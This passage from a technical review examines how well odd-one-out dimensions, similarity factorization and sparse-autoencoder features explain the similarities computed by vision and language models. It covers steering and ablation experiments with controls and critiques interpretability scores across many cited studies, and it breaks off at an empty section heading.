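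They matched each human dimension with the VGG-16 dimension that correlated with it most strongly. The best matches reached a correlation of 0.80, and the images at the top of both lists looked alike, but those further down differed. In one pair related to animals, the human dimension was consistently high for animals, while the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. In a pair related to string, the network's dimension also included objects that weren't string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

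The "animal" dimension may still describe VGG-16 accurately, since the network's choices shaped it, but the label "animal" is inaccurate. Someone who knew only the label would expect the network to pick the cage as the odd one out from a triplet of a cage and two animals, and could easily be wrong. Participants would have found this hard to notice when labelling the dimension, because they saw 30 images with weights from the highest down to about the top third, so an animal with a weight near zero would never have appeared.

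A more direct test of a label would be to show people two images from anywhere in the range and ask which has the higher weight. An even better test would be to have them use the labels to predict the network's choices on new triplets.

### Factoring the similarities directly

When a researcher already has the similarity scores, turning them into choices throws information away. Similarity-based representation factorization (SRF), which Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, introduced, works on the table of similarities itself. It looks for a table of non-negative weights $W$, with one row per item and one column per dimension, such that

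$$S \approx W W^\top$$

Each entry of $WW^\top$ is the dot product of two items' weights, so the similarity again comes entirely from shared dimensions. The method minimises the squared error over only the known entries of $S$, so it does not need a measured similarity for every pair of items.

The number of dimensions is hard to choose because the entries of a similarity table aren't independent. This weakens the natural test. That test hides some similarities, fits the rest with various numbers of dimensions and picks the number that predicts the hidden ones best. Suppose a single dimension produces all the similarities and the known entries are $S_{11} = 4$, $S_{12} = 6$ and $S_{13} = 8$. Then $S_{23}$ must be $6 \times 8 / 4 = 12$, so hiding it tests nothing. The same problem arises with more dimensions, and it favours fits with too many of them.

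SRF therefore discards part of the table before validation begins. This may not fully remove the problem. For the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, each training set still had about 71% of the pairs, or about 16 similarities per fitted weight. The researchers warn that surplus dimensions can fit noise and still look semantically coherent. A sensible-looking group of images is therefore not enough to show that a dimension is real.

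In simulations with known dimensions, SRF recovered them well when each item belonged to only a few and less well when the dimensions overlapped heavily. On CLIP's embeddings of 1,854 THINGS photographs, it selected 40 dimensions and reproduced the similarities with an $R^2$ of 0.88. That figure measures the fit to the full table, not the prediction of hidden entries. Because CLIP's embeddings have negative coordinates, the researchers used a similarity score that falls with the distance between two embeddings, $\exp(-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, instead of CLIP's usual cosine. This score ranks pairs in the same order as cosine only if all the embeddings have the same length.

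On the human THINGS choices, SRF used only the proportion of triplets in which people kept each pair together. It predicted 63.97% of held-out choices with 35 dimensions, and SPoSE predicted 64.12% with 66 dimensions. People agreed on repeated triplets 67.67% of the time. Since SRF and SPoSE did almost equally well with such different numbers of dimensions, the choices alone don't determine how many dimensions underlie them.

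The same kind of factorization also provides clear evidence that readable dimensions aren't necessarily the influential ones. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) split the similarities from each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions. They scored each dimension for universality, which is high if similar dimensions appear in many other models. Online raters then looked at the top 64 images for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no shared meaning or appearance in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal.

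The researchers measured each dimension's importance by removing it and recording how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the model's similarities. Across all dimensions, importance had almost no correlation with universality (0.01). Dimensions that few other models shared, and that people mostly couldn't interpret, contributed about as much to a model's similarities as the interpretable ones. This comparison is indirect because the correlation uses universality rather than the raters' labels. Still, a description that kept only the dimensions with good names would probably lose much of what the model treats as similar.

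Those readable dimensions were better at predicting people's choices. The more universal half of each model's dimensions matched human odd-one-out choices 42% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. So agreement with human judgements is a poor guide to how much a dimension matters to the model. Some of the unreadable dimensions may also be mixtures of features, since the method can't separate features stored in superposition. An SAE might split them into parts that people can name.

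### Asking a language model to choose

Companies often don't release their models' embeddings, but anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it which of three things is the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million such choices from each of two models, both long since replaced by newer ones. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 written descriptions of the THINGS objects and gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs. They then fitted SPoSE to each set of choices and kept 66 dimensions to match the human result.

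| Who chose | Accuracy on held-out choices | Ceiling | Share of the possible improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 74% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 91% |

The ceiling is the best accuracy possible given how inconsistent the answers are. Du and colleagues divide accuracy by the ceiling and report 87% for ChatGPT and 86% for Gemini, but those figures include the third of choices that guessing would get right. The last column subtracts the guessing rate from both accuracy and ceiling before dividing. By that measure, the dimensions miss about a quarter of what is predictable in the models' choices, but only a tenth in people's. More dimensions would probably not help much, because the predictions stopped improving at around 60. The models' choices may depend on the third item or on the wording in ways that a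 sum over shared dimensions can't express.

Most of the dimensions were easy to name. Both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles, as people do, along with narrower ones such as headwear and frozen treats. Colours and shapes were less prominent than in the human dimensions.

These dimensions describe the models' answers, which may not match how their embeddings are arranged. Du and colleagues checked this on two open models by comparing the similarities of 48 objects calculated from prompted choices with those calculated from embedding cosine distances. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 (about 30% shared variance) and 0.38 for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL (about 14%). Qwen2-VL's prompted choices also correlated much more strongly with human judgements (0.70) than its cosine distances did (0.42).

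*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) found a gap in the other direction for small language models. It used a slightly different task, in which people had judged which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The researchers got the model's choices in two ways. They either took the word whose embedding had the higher cosine similarity to the third word's, or asked the model directly in a prompt. They scored each method by how often its choices matched the human majority on 2,539 triplets, where guessing gives about 50%.

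| Model | Embedding choices | Prompted choices | Triplets on which the two could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 36–76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 32–72% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 9–51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0–36% |

The last column follows from the two scores, counting an unusable answer as a difference. If one method matches people on 80% of two-way choices and the other on 48%, they must differ on at least 32% of them. Llama-3.1-8B's two scores are equal, so its two sets of choices could be identical, or they could differ on more than a third of the triplets by making different mistakes. Linhardt and colleagues compared each set with people's choices, so we can't tell from these scores how often the two sets agreed with each other.

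The gap mostly disappears in the largest models tested, which suggests that the small models' embeddings contained the information but the models couldn't use it to answer the question. Dimensions fitted to the prompted choices of the two smallest models would have little to do with word meaning, since those choices were no better than guessing. The embedding scores also had an advantage because they came from whichever layer agreed best with people.

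A model's measured similarities also depend on how it is asked. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated a language model's similarities from its odd-one-out choices and from its ratings of pairs. The estimate from choices accounted for 80% of the variance in distances derived from human odd-one-out choices, and the estimate from ratings accounted for only 14%. A prompted model therefore may not have one set of similarities for a dictionary to explain. A test has to specify whether the features should predict the cosines at a particular layer or the answers to a particular question, because success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

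### What each method guarantees

Fitting dimensions to choices optimises them for the behaviour they are supposed to explain, so their accuracy on the triplets used in the fit is weak evidence. Useful tests need held-out data. The easiest of these tests uses new triplets of familiar items. New items are harder because they have no weights until something like the VGG-16 regression supplies them, and any error in the regression carries over to the predicted choices.

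The high $R^2$ values for VGG-16 show that its activations contain information about the dimensions, but not that the network uses it. A regression on the activations can predict any weighted sum of them with an $R^2$ of 100%, even if the weights are random. To show that the network relies on the information, a researcher would have to alter it inside the network and see whether the output changes.

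SAE features come with no comparable guarantee about choices, but the encoder works on any new input without an extra regression. Each feature also has a direction in the model's own embedding space that a researcher can strengthen or remove. An SAE has thousands of features, so it might capture fine distinctions that 70 dimensions miss.

Both approaches could be tested on the same held-out triplets, with choices calculated from the same embeddings. One score would come from the fitted dimensions and the other from the SAE features that two items share, leaving out the cross terms. The fitted dimensions should do better on broad contrasts, which they were made to capture. If the SAE features came close on those contrasts and did better on triplets of very similar items, that would be strong evidence that they capture what the model treats as similar.

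## What changes when a single feature is altered

A feature can predict what a model does without helping to produce it. Suppose a model groups legal documents because of their legal terms. A feature for formal language would be active on most of those documents and predict the grouping well, but removing it might change nothing. Researchers test whether a feature contributes by altering it and measuring the change in the similarities or the output.

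### Steps and controls

An intervention on feature $k$ has five steps:

1. Encode the embedding $x$ to get its activations $z$.
2. Change $z_k$ to a new value $v$ (zero removes the feature).
3. Decode the altered activations.
4. Add back the reconstruction error $e$.
5. Put the result in place of $x$, then run the rest of the model or recalculate the similarity scores.

Without step 4, the output would also change because of everything the SAE fails to rebuild, and nobody could separate that effect from the feature's. With it, the offset, the error and the other features stay as they were, so the new embedding is simply

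$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (v - z_k)\, w_k$$

The procedure moves $x$ along one direction. Some researchers skip the encoder and add a chosen multiple of $w_k$ directly to $x$, a common form of steering.

Almost any large change to a model's activations will change its output, so an experiment that alters one feature needs controls. The simplest is to alter a random feature, but that feature may be rarely active or too weak to have an effect. A feature that is active about as often and as strongly as the one being tested makes a fairer comparison. Researchers can also add a vector of the same length as the original change but in a random direction, which shows how much the size of the change alone affects the output.

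In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used matched controls to test features in the small language model Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words, and the model had to label a new list of words. The researchers kept only examples that the model got right and found nine features that were active on at least 90% of them. Removing all nine, with the error restored, cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features of similar frequency and strength left accuracy at an average of 93.6% across 20 such sets. Because removing the control features also lowered accuracy, by 6.4 points, a small drop would have been hard to interpret without them.

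### Removing a feature from an embedding

When the dictionary describes the final embedding, there are no later layers to run, and the effect on similarity is a matter of arithmetic. Removing feature $k$ from a query $x$ changes its dot product with a document $y$ by

$$(x - z_k w_k) \cdot y - x \cdot y = -z_k\,(w_k \cdot y)$$

The shift depends on the feature's activation in the query and on how far the document points along the feature's direction. Because of the cross terms, the dot product can shift even when the feature is inactive in the document. In the toy dictionary, B is $1.75w_1 + 3.75w_3$. Removing feature 3 from B lowers its dot product with A ($5w_3$) by 18.75 and with C ($10w_1$) by 22.5, so the drop is larger for C even though feature 3 is inactive there.

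If the researcher removes the feature from both embeddings, the change is

$$-z_k\,(w_k \cdot y) - z'_k\,(w_k \cdot x) + z_k z'_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The last term corrects for subtracting the shared contribution twice.

Cosine also depends on the lengths of the embeddings. Altering only the query divides every document's score by the same new length, though, so the order of the documents still follows from the dot products. Suppose the documents have length one, and a researcher raises the feature in the query by $\delta$. A document $y_1$ that points further along $w_k$ than $y_2$ will rank above it once

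$$\delta > \frac{x \cdot y_2 - x \cdot y_1}{w_k \cdot y_1 - w_k \cdot y_2}$$

A large enough $\delta$ will always reorder the results, because as $\delta$ grows, the ranking approaches the one that a search for $w_k$ itself would give, whatever the original query. A reordering therefore means more if a change within the feature's usual range produces it.

### A "germany" feature in CLIP

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) edited CLIP's image embeddings in this way. They used a Matryoshka SAE with 6,144 features. An average image activated about 17% of them, or roughly 1,050, which is more than the embedding's 768 dimensions. They named features by comparing the features' directions with CLIP's embeddings of words, and 140 names passed their checks.

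They took a photograph of an Irish police car and raised its "germany" activation from 0.3 to 20 and then to 30. After converting the result back into a CLIP embedding, they looked for its nearest neighbours among the ImageNet validation photographs. The original photograph was still the closest match, though its distance grew. The second neighbour changed to a German police car. (The paper describes the car it displaced as Irish in one place and British in another.)

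This is the change expected from the feature's name, and the subject of the photograph stayed the same. But activations of 20 and 30 are 67 and 100 times the original 0.3. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that very high activations are rare and belong to images dominated by a single concept, so a street photograph with "germany" at 30 is probably unlike anything in the data. The shift in each dot product is also proportional to the change in activation, so raising the feature to 20 moves the scores about 66 times as far as removing it would. The experiment shows that the direction leads from other police cars to German ones, but it provides very little evidence about whether "germany" influenced the original neighbours at its natural activation.

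It is also a single example without a control. Raising a random feature to 30 might well have changed the second neighbour too, though probably not to a German car. A stronger test would use many photographs and report the lowest activation at which German cars move up, which can be calculated from the inequality above.

Zaigrajew and colleagues made similar edits to test a gender classifier trained on CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" pushed its answer towards male, and raising "blonde" pushed it towards female. The classifier had only one layer, so each effect again depends on a dot product, here between the feature's direction and the classifier's weights. The researchers suggest that the levels at which the probabilities flatten out help measure how strong each association is. However, some flattening is inevitable because a probability can't go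 above one or below zero.

### When later layers process the change

A language model's SAE usually sits partway through the network, and the layers after it can amplify, redirect or cancel a change. When they do, the calculated shift in similarity holds only at the layer where the researcher made the edit.

Even within a single layer, the directions in the dictionary can be a poor guide to which features a change will affect. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, trained separate SAEs on the vectors that enter and leave a layer of Pythia-160M and on the update that part of the layer adds. They removed one update feature at a time and counted an effect as strong if a feature in the outgoing vector changed by at least two standard deviations. They found 38,125 strong effects, each involving an incoming feature, an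 update feature and an outgoing feature. In 88% of them, the outgoing feature's direction had a cosine below 0.7 with the directions of both other features.

A high cosine was still informative, because the effect was strong in 70% of combinations where the update feature and the outgoing feature had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all combinations tested. But cosine missed most of the strong effects, possibly because it ignores the size of the activation. A strongly active feature that points only partly towards another can still change it a lot. In a partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B, 54% of strong effects had low cosines.

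Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure how consistent a feature's effect on the output is. They remove the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active. At the SAE's own layer, the change always has the same direction, $-w_k$, and only its size varies. They then run the rest of the model and record the change in the logits, the scores the model gives to every possible next token. For context $c$, this is

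$$\Delta_c = \mathrm{logits}(\hat{x}_c - z_k w_k) - \mathrm{logits}(\hat{x}_c)$$

Both runs start from the reconstruction $\hat{x}_c$, an alternative to restoring the error that also keeps it out of the comparison. The drawback is that the results describe a model running on reconstructions. FEGA next scales each effect to length one, calling it $v_c$, and averages the cosines between all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

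$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} v_c \cdot v_{c'}$$

If $C$ is close to one, the feature pushes the output the same way every time. If $C$ is low, the effects may lie along one line but point in opposite directions, form a few distinct groups, or spread over a space of a few dimensions. FEGA tests for each of these patterns in turn. It labels the effects diffuse if they spread over many dimensions, and leaves them unlabelled if no description fits.

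The researchers applied FEGA to two sets of features, drawn from three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 features each. One set came from a search for features that control which country the model names for a city. The other contained features that were active on nearly all examples of four tasks, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or translating a word after seeing examples.

| Effect on the output | Country, ReLU SAE | Country, TopK SAE | Country, Matryoshka SAE | Four tasks, all SAEs |
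|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Opposite or grouped directions | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| A few dimensions | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 1.3% |
| Diffuse | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| No label | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |
| Features analysed | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |

Hardly any feature pushed the output in a single direction. This makes sense for the four tasks, because a feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise the scores of different words. A feature can be important even if its effect is diffuse or unlabelled. This set includes the nine features whose removal ruined the trigger-word task, and only one of them had an effect confined to a few dimensions.

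The country features are more surprising, since we might expect a feature for France to do much the same thing wherever it is active. But the search for them returned 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, a fifth of the dictionary, and they can't all be about countries. The table leaves out those with fewer than eight usable contexts. The largest group in every column also has no label, and the boundaries between labels depend on cut-offs that Hoang and colleagues chose. Single directions are clearly rare in these samples, but the other percentages are less certain, and all the results come from one layer of one model.

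### When more of a feature gives less of what it names

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with it at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show that the result can differ at other strengths. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose top texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", as in "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and sampled 12 answers to each at five strengths. For scale, the vectors they altered had an average length of about 1,577.

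| Amount of the feature's direction added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Lowering the feature reduced disclaimers, as expected from its label, but so did raising it. At +500 the model often adopted a contemplative voice instead ("I ponder on the nature of thought"). This change in voice is real, but the model was also starting to break down. A standard check for broken output flagged none of the 96 answers at +500, but only 12 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering.

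A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Lowering it cut the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61%. The model also spoke as "we" in all 36 answers, up from 6% without steering, and the text was about as varied as normal. This effect would not be expected from the feature's disclaimer label. Such effects may be uncommon, since the researchers screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch of this kind.

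They also found an effect that testing one feature at a time would miss. At moderate strength, subtracting the disclaimer feature, a "philosophy of mind" feature or a "wonder" feature by itself left Qwen's recipes and instructions intact. Subtracting all three together sometimes produced a recipe with normal headings but meaningless codes in place of ingredients. A strict test for such codes flagged 7 of 72 answers with all three subtracted, compared with none of 360 when other sets of three features were subtracted, matched for the size of the intervention, and 6 of 2,400 with random directions of similar size. The other sets often did more damage overall, but of a different kind. The remaining features can apparently make up for the loss of one, so a feature may matter even if subtracting it alone seems to have no effect.

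### A feature that predicts a choice without controlling it

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), a study of cultural advice, shows the clearest gap between prediction and control. The researchers gave language models everyday situations in 75 countries along with a false claim about local custom, for example that people in Indonesia open gifts as soon as they receive them. A model resists the claim if its advice still follows the documented custom.

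In Qwen-3.5-27B, a single feature predicted, before the answer began, whether the model would resist, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 depending on the layer. AUROC here is the probability that the feature is more active in a case where the model goes on to resist than in one where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier using the whole embedding did only slightly better, at 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then altered the feature while the model answered 200 of the prompts.

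| Change | Answers that resist |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2% |
| Predictive feature off | 46.2% |
| Predictive feature on | 49.5% |
| Predictive feature on, triple strength | 49.5% |
| Random feature on | 46.0% |

Turning the feature on raised resistance by 3.5 points compared with the random feature, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7. The intervention changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers, so it wasn't too weak to have any effect. A different intervention did shift the behaviour substantially. When Arif and colleagues erased the false claim from the model's internal vectors at an earlier layer, resistance rose from 47.0% to 76.5%.

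They conclude that by the later layers many directions carry the decision and the feature only reflects it. They couldn't change the feature earlier because no single feature before layer 30 predicted resistance well. The feature was also active when the stated custom was true, on 65% of the answers that went against the custom and 17% of those that followed it. It seems to track whether the model is about to depart from what the prompt says, so even a label like "rejects false claims" would have been wrong.

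### Separate features with overlapping effects

A feature that responds to only one property may still affect others when it is altered. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 383,000 sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B represent these sentences. The features scored well on a standard measure of disentanglement because most responded to only one property.

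The researchers then picked one feature for each value of a property, such as "positive" or "science", and set it to five times its highest activation in training. Classifiers on the model's last layer measured how the probability $p$ of every value changed. The selectivity of the feature for value $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta \log p_i|}{\sum_j |\Delta \log p_j|}$$

Here $j$ runs over the values of the other three properties. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, SAE type and training data. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. The sum covers seven to nine values, so each moves about half as much as the target on average. The best single feature in each combination usually scored between 0.6 and 1.2. The very strong push may have caused some of the side effects, but disentanglement scores did not indicate that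 they would occur.

### Choosing features by their effect

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these experiments often altered the wrong features. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Arad and colleagues that the features that detect a concept in the input are distinct from those that control it in the output. Researchers who want control would then choose features by their effect, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe features by what they promote. This reply is fair for the cultural study, where the researchers chose the feature because it predicted the behaviour. It is weaker for the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, who chose each feature by its estimated effect on the last layer and still found low selectivity.

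A single feature may also be only part of a concept. In the same study, classifiers needed at least ten features before their accuracy began to level off, so altering one might be an unfair test. When the researchers altered two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 or higher. The side effects of altering a pair can therefore be predicted from those of altering each feature alone.

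A feature can behave consistently even when its label is wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe a feature of Llama 3.1 8B that is labelled "references to coffee" but is also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The effect matched the string of letters that activated the feature, not the label. Their evidence consists of selected examples, and the results depended heavily on the settings. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaos, while steering in late layers often did little.

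If a researcher picks a feature because removing it changes a ranking, that change can't also serve as a test of the feature, so the effect has to appear again on new inputs. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) ran a test of this kind with 300 features in each of four language models. Duan steered with each feature and measured how consistent its effect on the output was and how many later features it disturbed. Duan then fitted a regression to predict both from properties known without steering, such as how crowded the directions around the feature are.

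On fresh text, the features with the best predictions steered more cleanly than those with the worst, but how they were better varied by model. In GPT-2 Small they were more consistent and less disruptive. In Pythia-70M they were reliably better only on consistency, in Llama-3.1-8B only on disruption, and in Gemma-2-2B the benefit was partial. None of these measures uses the features' names, so a researcher who wants to explain a similarity by naming a feature still has to check that the feature's effect fits its name.

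## Whether interpretability scores predict behaviour

A dictionary can have 100,000 features, which is too many to test by altering them one at a time. Researchers often judge a dictionary by an interpretability score instead, because a language model can compute one with little compute. The score would be a useful shortcut if dictionaries with high scores also reproduced a model's similarities well. However, the SimLM dictionaries with clearer features preserved the similarity rankings less well. Larger studies compare interpretability with steering, editing or classification rather than with similarity, so their evidence is less direct. Its relevance also depends on what each score measures.

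### Predicting activations from a description

The most common score tests a feature's description. A judge, usually a language model, sees only the description and $M$ new inputs, and predicts which of them activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $y_m$ is 1 if the feature is active on input $m$ and 0 if it isn't, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's prediction. If half the inputs activate the feature, guessing scores 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each text are highlighted and the judge decides whether the feature is active on them. In simulation, the judge predicts the strength of each activation, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

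These scores can be high even when a description is too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on texts about violin concertos, and its description is "music". The judge correctly accepts all 50 activating texts. If 2% of other texts are about music, the judge wrongly accepts one of 50 random texts, and the score is 0.99.

### Finding the intruder

A low score can also mean that the description was bad, even if the feature has a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, leave out the description and use an intruder test like the one for SimLM's features. Their test has only four activating texts, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. The two researchers judged 105 features of the small language model SmolLM2 themselves and were right 64% of the time on average. The scores of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation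 of 0.83 with theirs.

Accuracy depended on how strongly the feature was active, and was 78% when the four texts came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. In another experiment, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a text from the bottom tenth among four from the top tenth 51% of the time, so texts that activate a feature strongly often look different from texts that activate it weakly. A name that fits the strongest examples may therefore not fit weaker ones, as happened with the "animal" label for VGG-16.

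Judges can also succeed by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, using a related task in which participants see some images that strongly activate a unit and some that barely do, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal little about the unit. Scores should then have fallen to chance, 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for the image network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. An earlier study had found ResNet-50 more interpretable, by 83% to 80%, but the order reverses when these baselines are subtracted.

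### The monosemanticity score and its circularity

A third kind of score needs no judge. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the monosemanticity score, which is high if the images that activate a feature resemble one another. They describe it as the average similarity of image pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature. Written as an ordinary weighted average, it is

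$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of feature $k$ on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. Suppose three images have activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, the first and third 0.2, and the second and third 0.3. The plain average of the similarities is 0.47, but the score is 0.78 because it gives the most weight to the first pair, where both images activate the feature strongly.

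The score becomes circular if the similarities come from the same encoder as the features. Feature $k$ contributes $z_k z'_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2$ to the dot product of two images with activations $z_k$ and $z'_k$. The score gives the most weight to pairs for which this contribution is large, which are the pairs that the feature has already made more similar. Even a random direction would score somewhat higher for this reason. A high score would then be poor evidence that the feature explains the encoder's similarities, unless it clearly beat the scores of random directions.

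Pach and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the similarities from a different encoder. But their score then measures whether the images are similar in that other model. Suppose a feature makes images of dogs and tractors similar in the first encoder because both show grass. The feature would get a low score if the second encoder's similarities don't depend on backgrounds, even though it correctly explains the first encoder's behaviour.

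*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) uses the SAE itself to measure how similar images are. Its score for a feature is the average Jaccard overlap between the sets of features active in the images that activate it. This is circular in another way, because any two of these images share at least the feature being tested. Near-copies of a feature in the dictionary would also raise its score, since images that activate one copy would usually activate the others.

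Researchers can also use a similarity model that imitates people. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used image similarity measures in place of human participants in the two-image task. Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), in *AutoPsych*, apply the idea to odd-one-out choices with models such as DreamSim, which were pretrained to mimic human judgements. One score measures how consistent a feature's most activating inputs look, and another measures how many distinct concepts a set of features covers. Neither score needs a description, so both can cover features that are hard to put into words. But they favour features that group images as people do, which may not be how the network groups them.

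### Interpretability and steering across 90 dictionaries

The largest comparison between interpretability and behaviour concerns steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, of which 50 to 820 were active per token. The interpretability score measured how well a feature's activations could be predicted from its description.

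To measure steering, they steered the model with one feature at a time while it followed an instruction. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the feature's concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a feature that expresses its concept perfectly but ruins the grammar scores zero.

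Wang and colleagues then compared how the interpretability and steering scores ranked each pair of SAEs. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the SAE with the more interpretable features was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

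The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54 at 50 active features per token. It fell to 0.18 at 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each correlation comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the 0.54 was clearly different from zero.

Wang and colleagues suspected that features with no useful effect were weakening the correlation, so they looked for a way to select features that steer well. They amplified one feature at a time and measured the change in

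$$C_m(p) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in \text{top } m} \log p_j$$

where the sum covers the $m$ most likely next tokens and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. They favoured features that changed this value most, in either direction. The method ignores the features' descriptions.

| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
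| Earlier selection method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Largest change in next-token probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection at least doubled the steering score, though the best score was still far below the maximum of 2. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.5% over the earlier method, which also chose features by their effect on the output. The scores in the table give a gain of about 30%, so the larger figure may be an average of the percentage gains for individual SAEs. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

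They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes once the best features have been selected. They base this on a correlation of −0.07 between each SAE's interpretability score and the percentage by which selection improved its steering. So SAEs with more interpretable features didn't benefit more from selection, but they could still have steered better afterwards, because they tended to start from higher steering scores. A direct test would compare the interpretability of the selected features with how well those features steer.

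### Random networks

Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and randomized Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used fuzzing to score 100 features from each SAE. The gap between trained and randomized models was narrower in the larger models.

Scores dropped to about the level of guessing in a control where Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared. This control removed the consistent link between tokens and vectors that the randomized networks had kept. If an input vector is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$. The directions change but the activations $z$ stay the same, so an SAE may still be able to find them. The researchers got similar results when they passed simulated data through a small random network with a nonlinearity, but they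 leave open which mechanism explains the results for language models.

A randomized network also has similarity behaviour, because texts that share tokens can end up with similar vectors. Features tied to single tokens might explain those similarities well. The experiment therefore shows that a high interpretability score isn't evidence of learning, but not that the features misrepresent the network.

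The researchers did find a measure that distinguished the trained networks from the randomized ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that is active on only one token has zero entropy. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as we would expect if later features are more abstract, and stayed lower in the randomized models.

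### Random dictionaries

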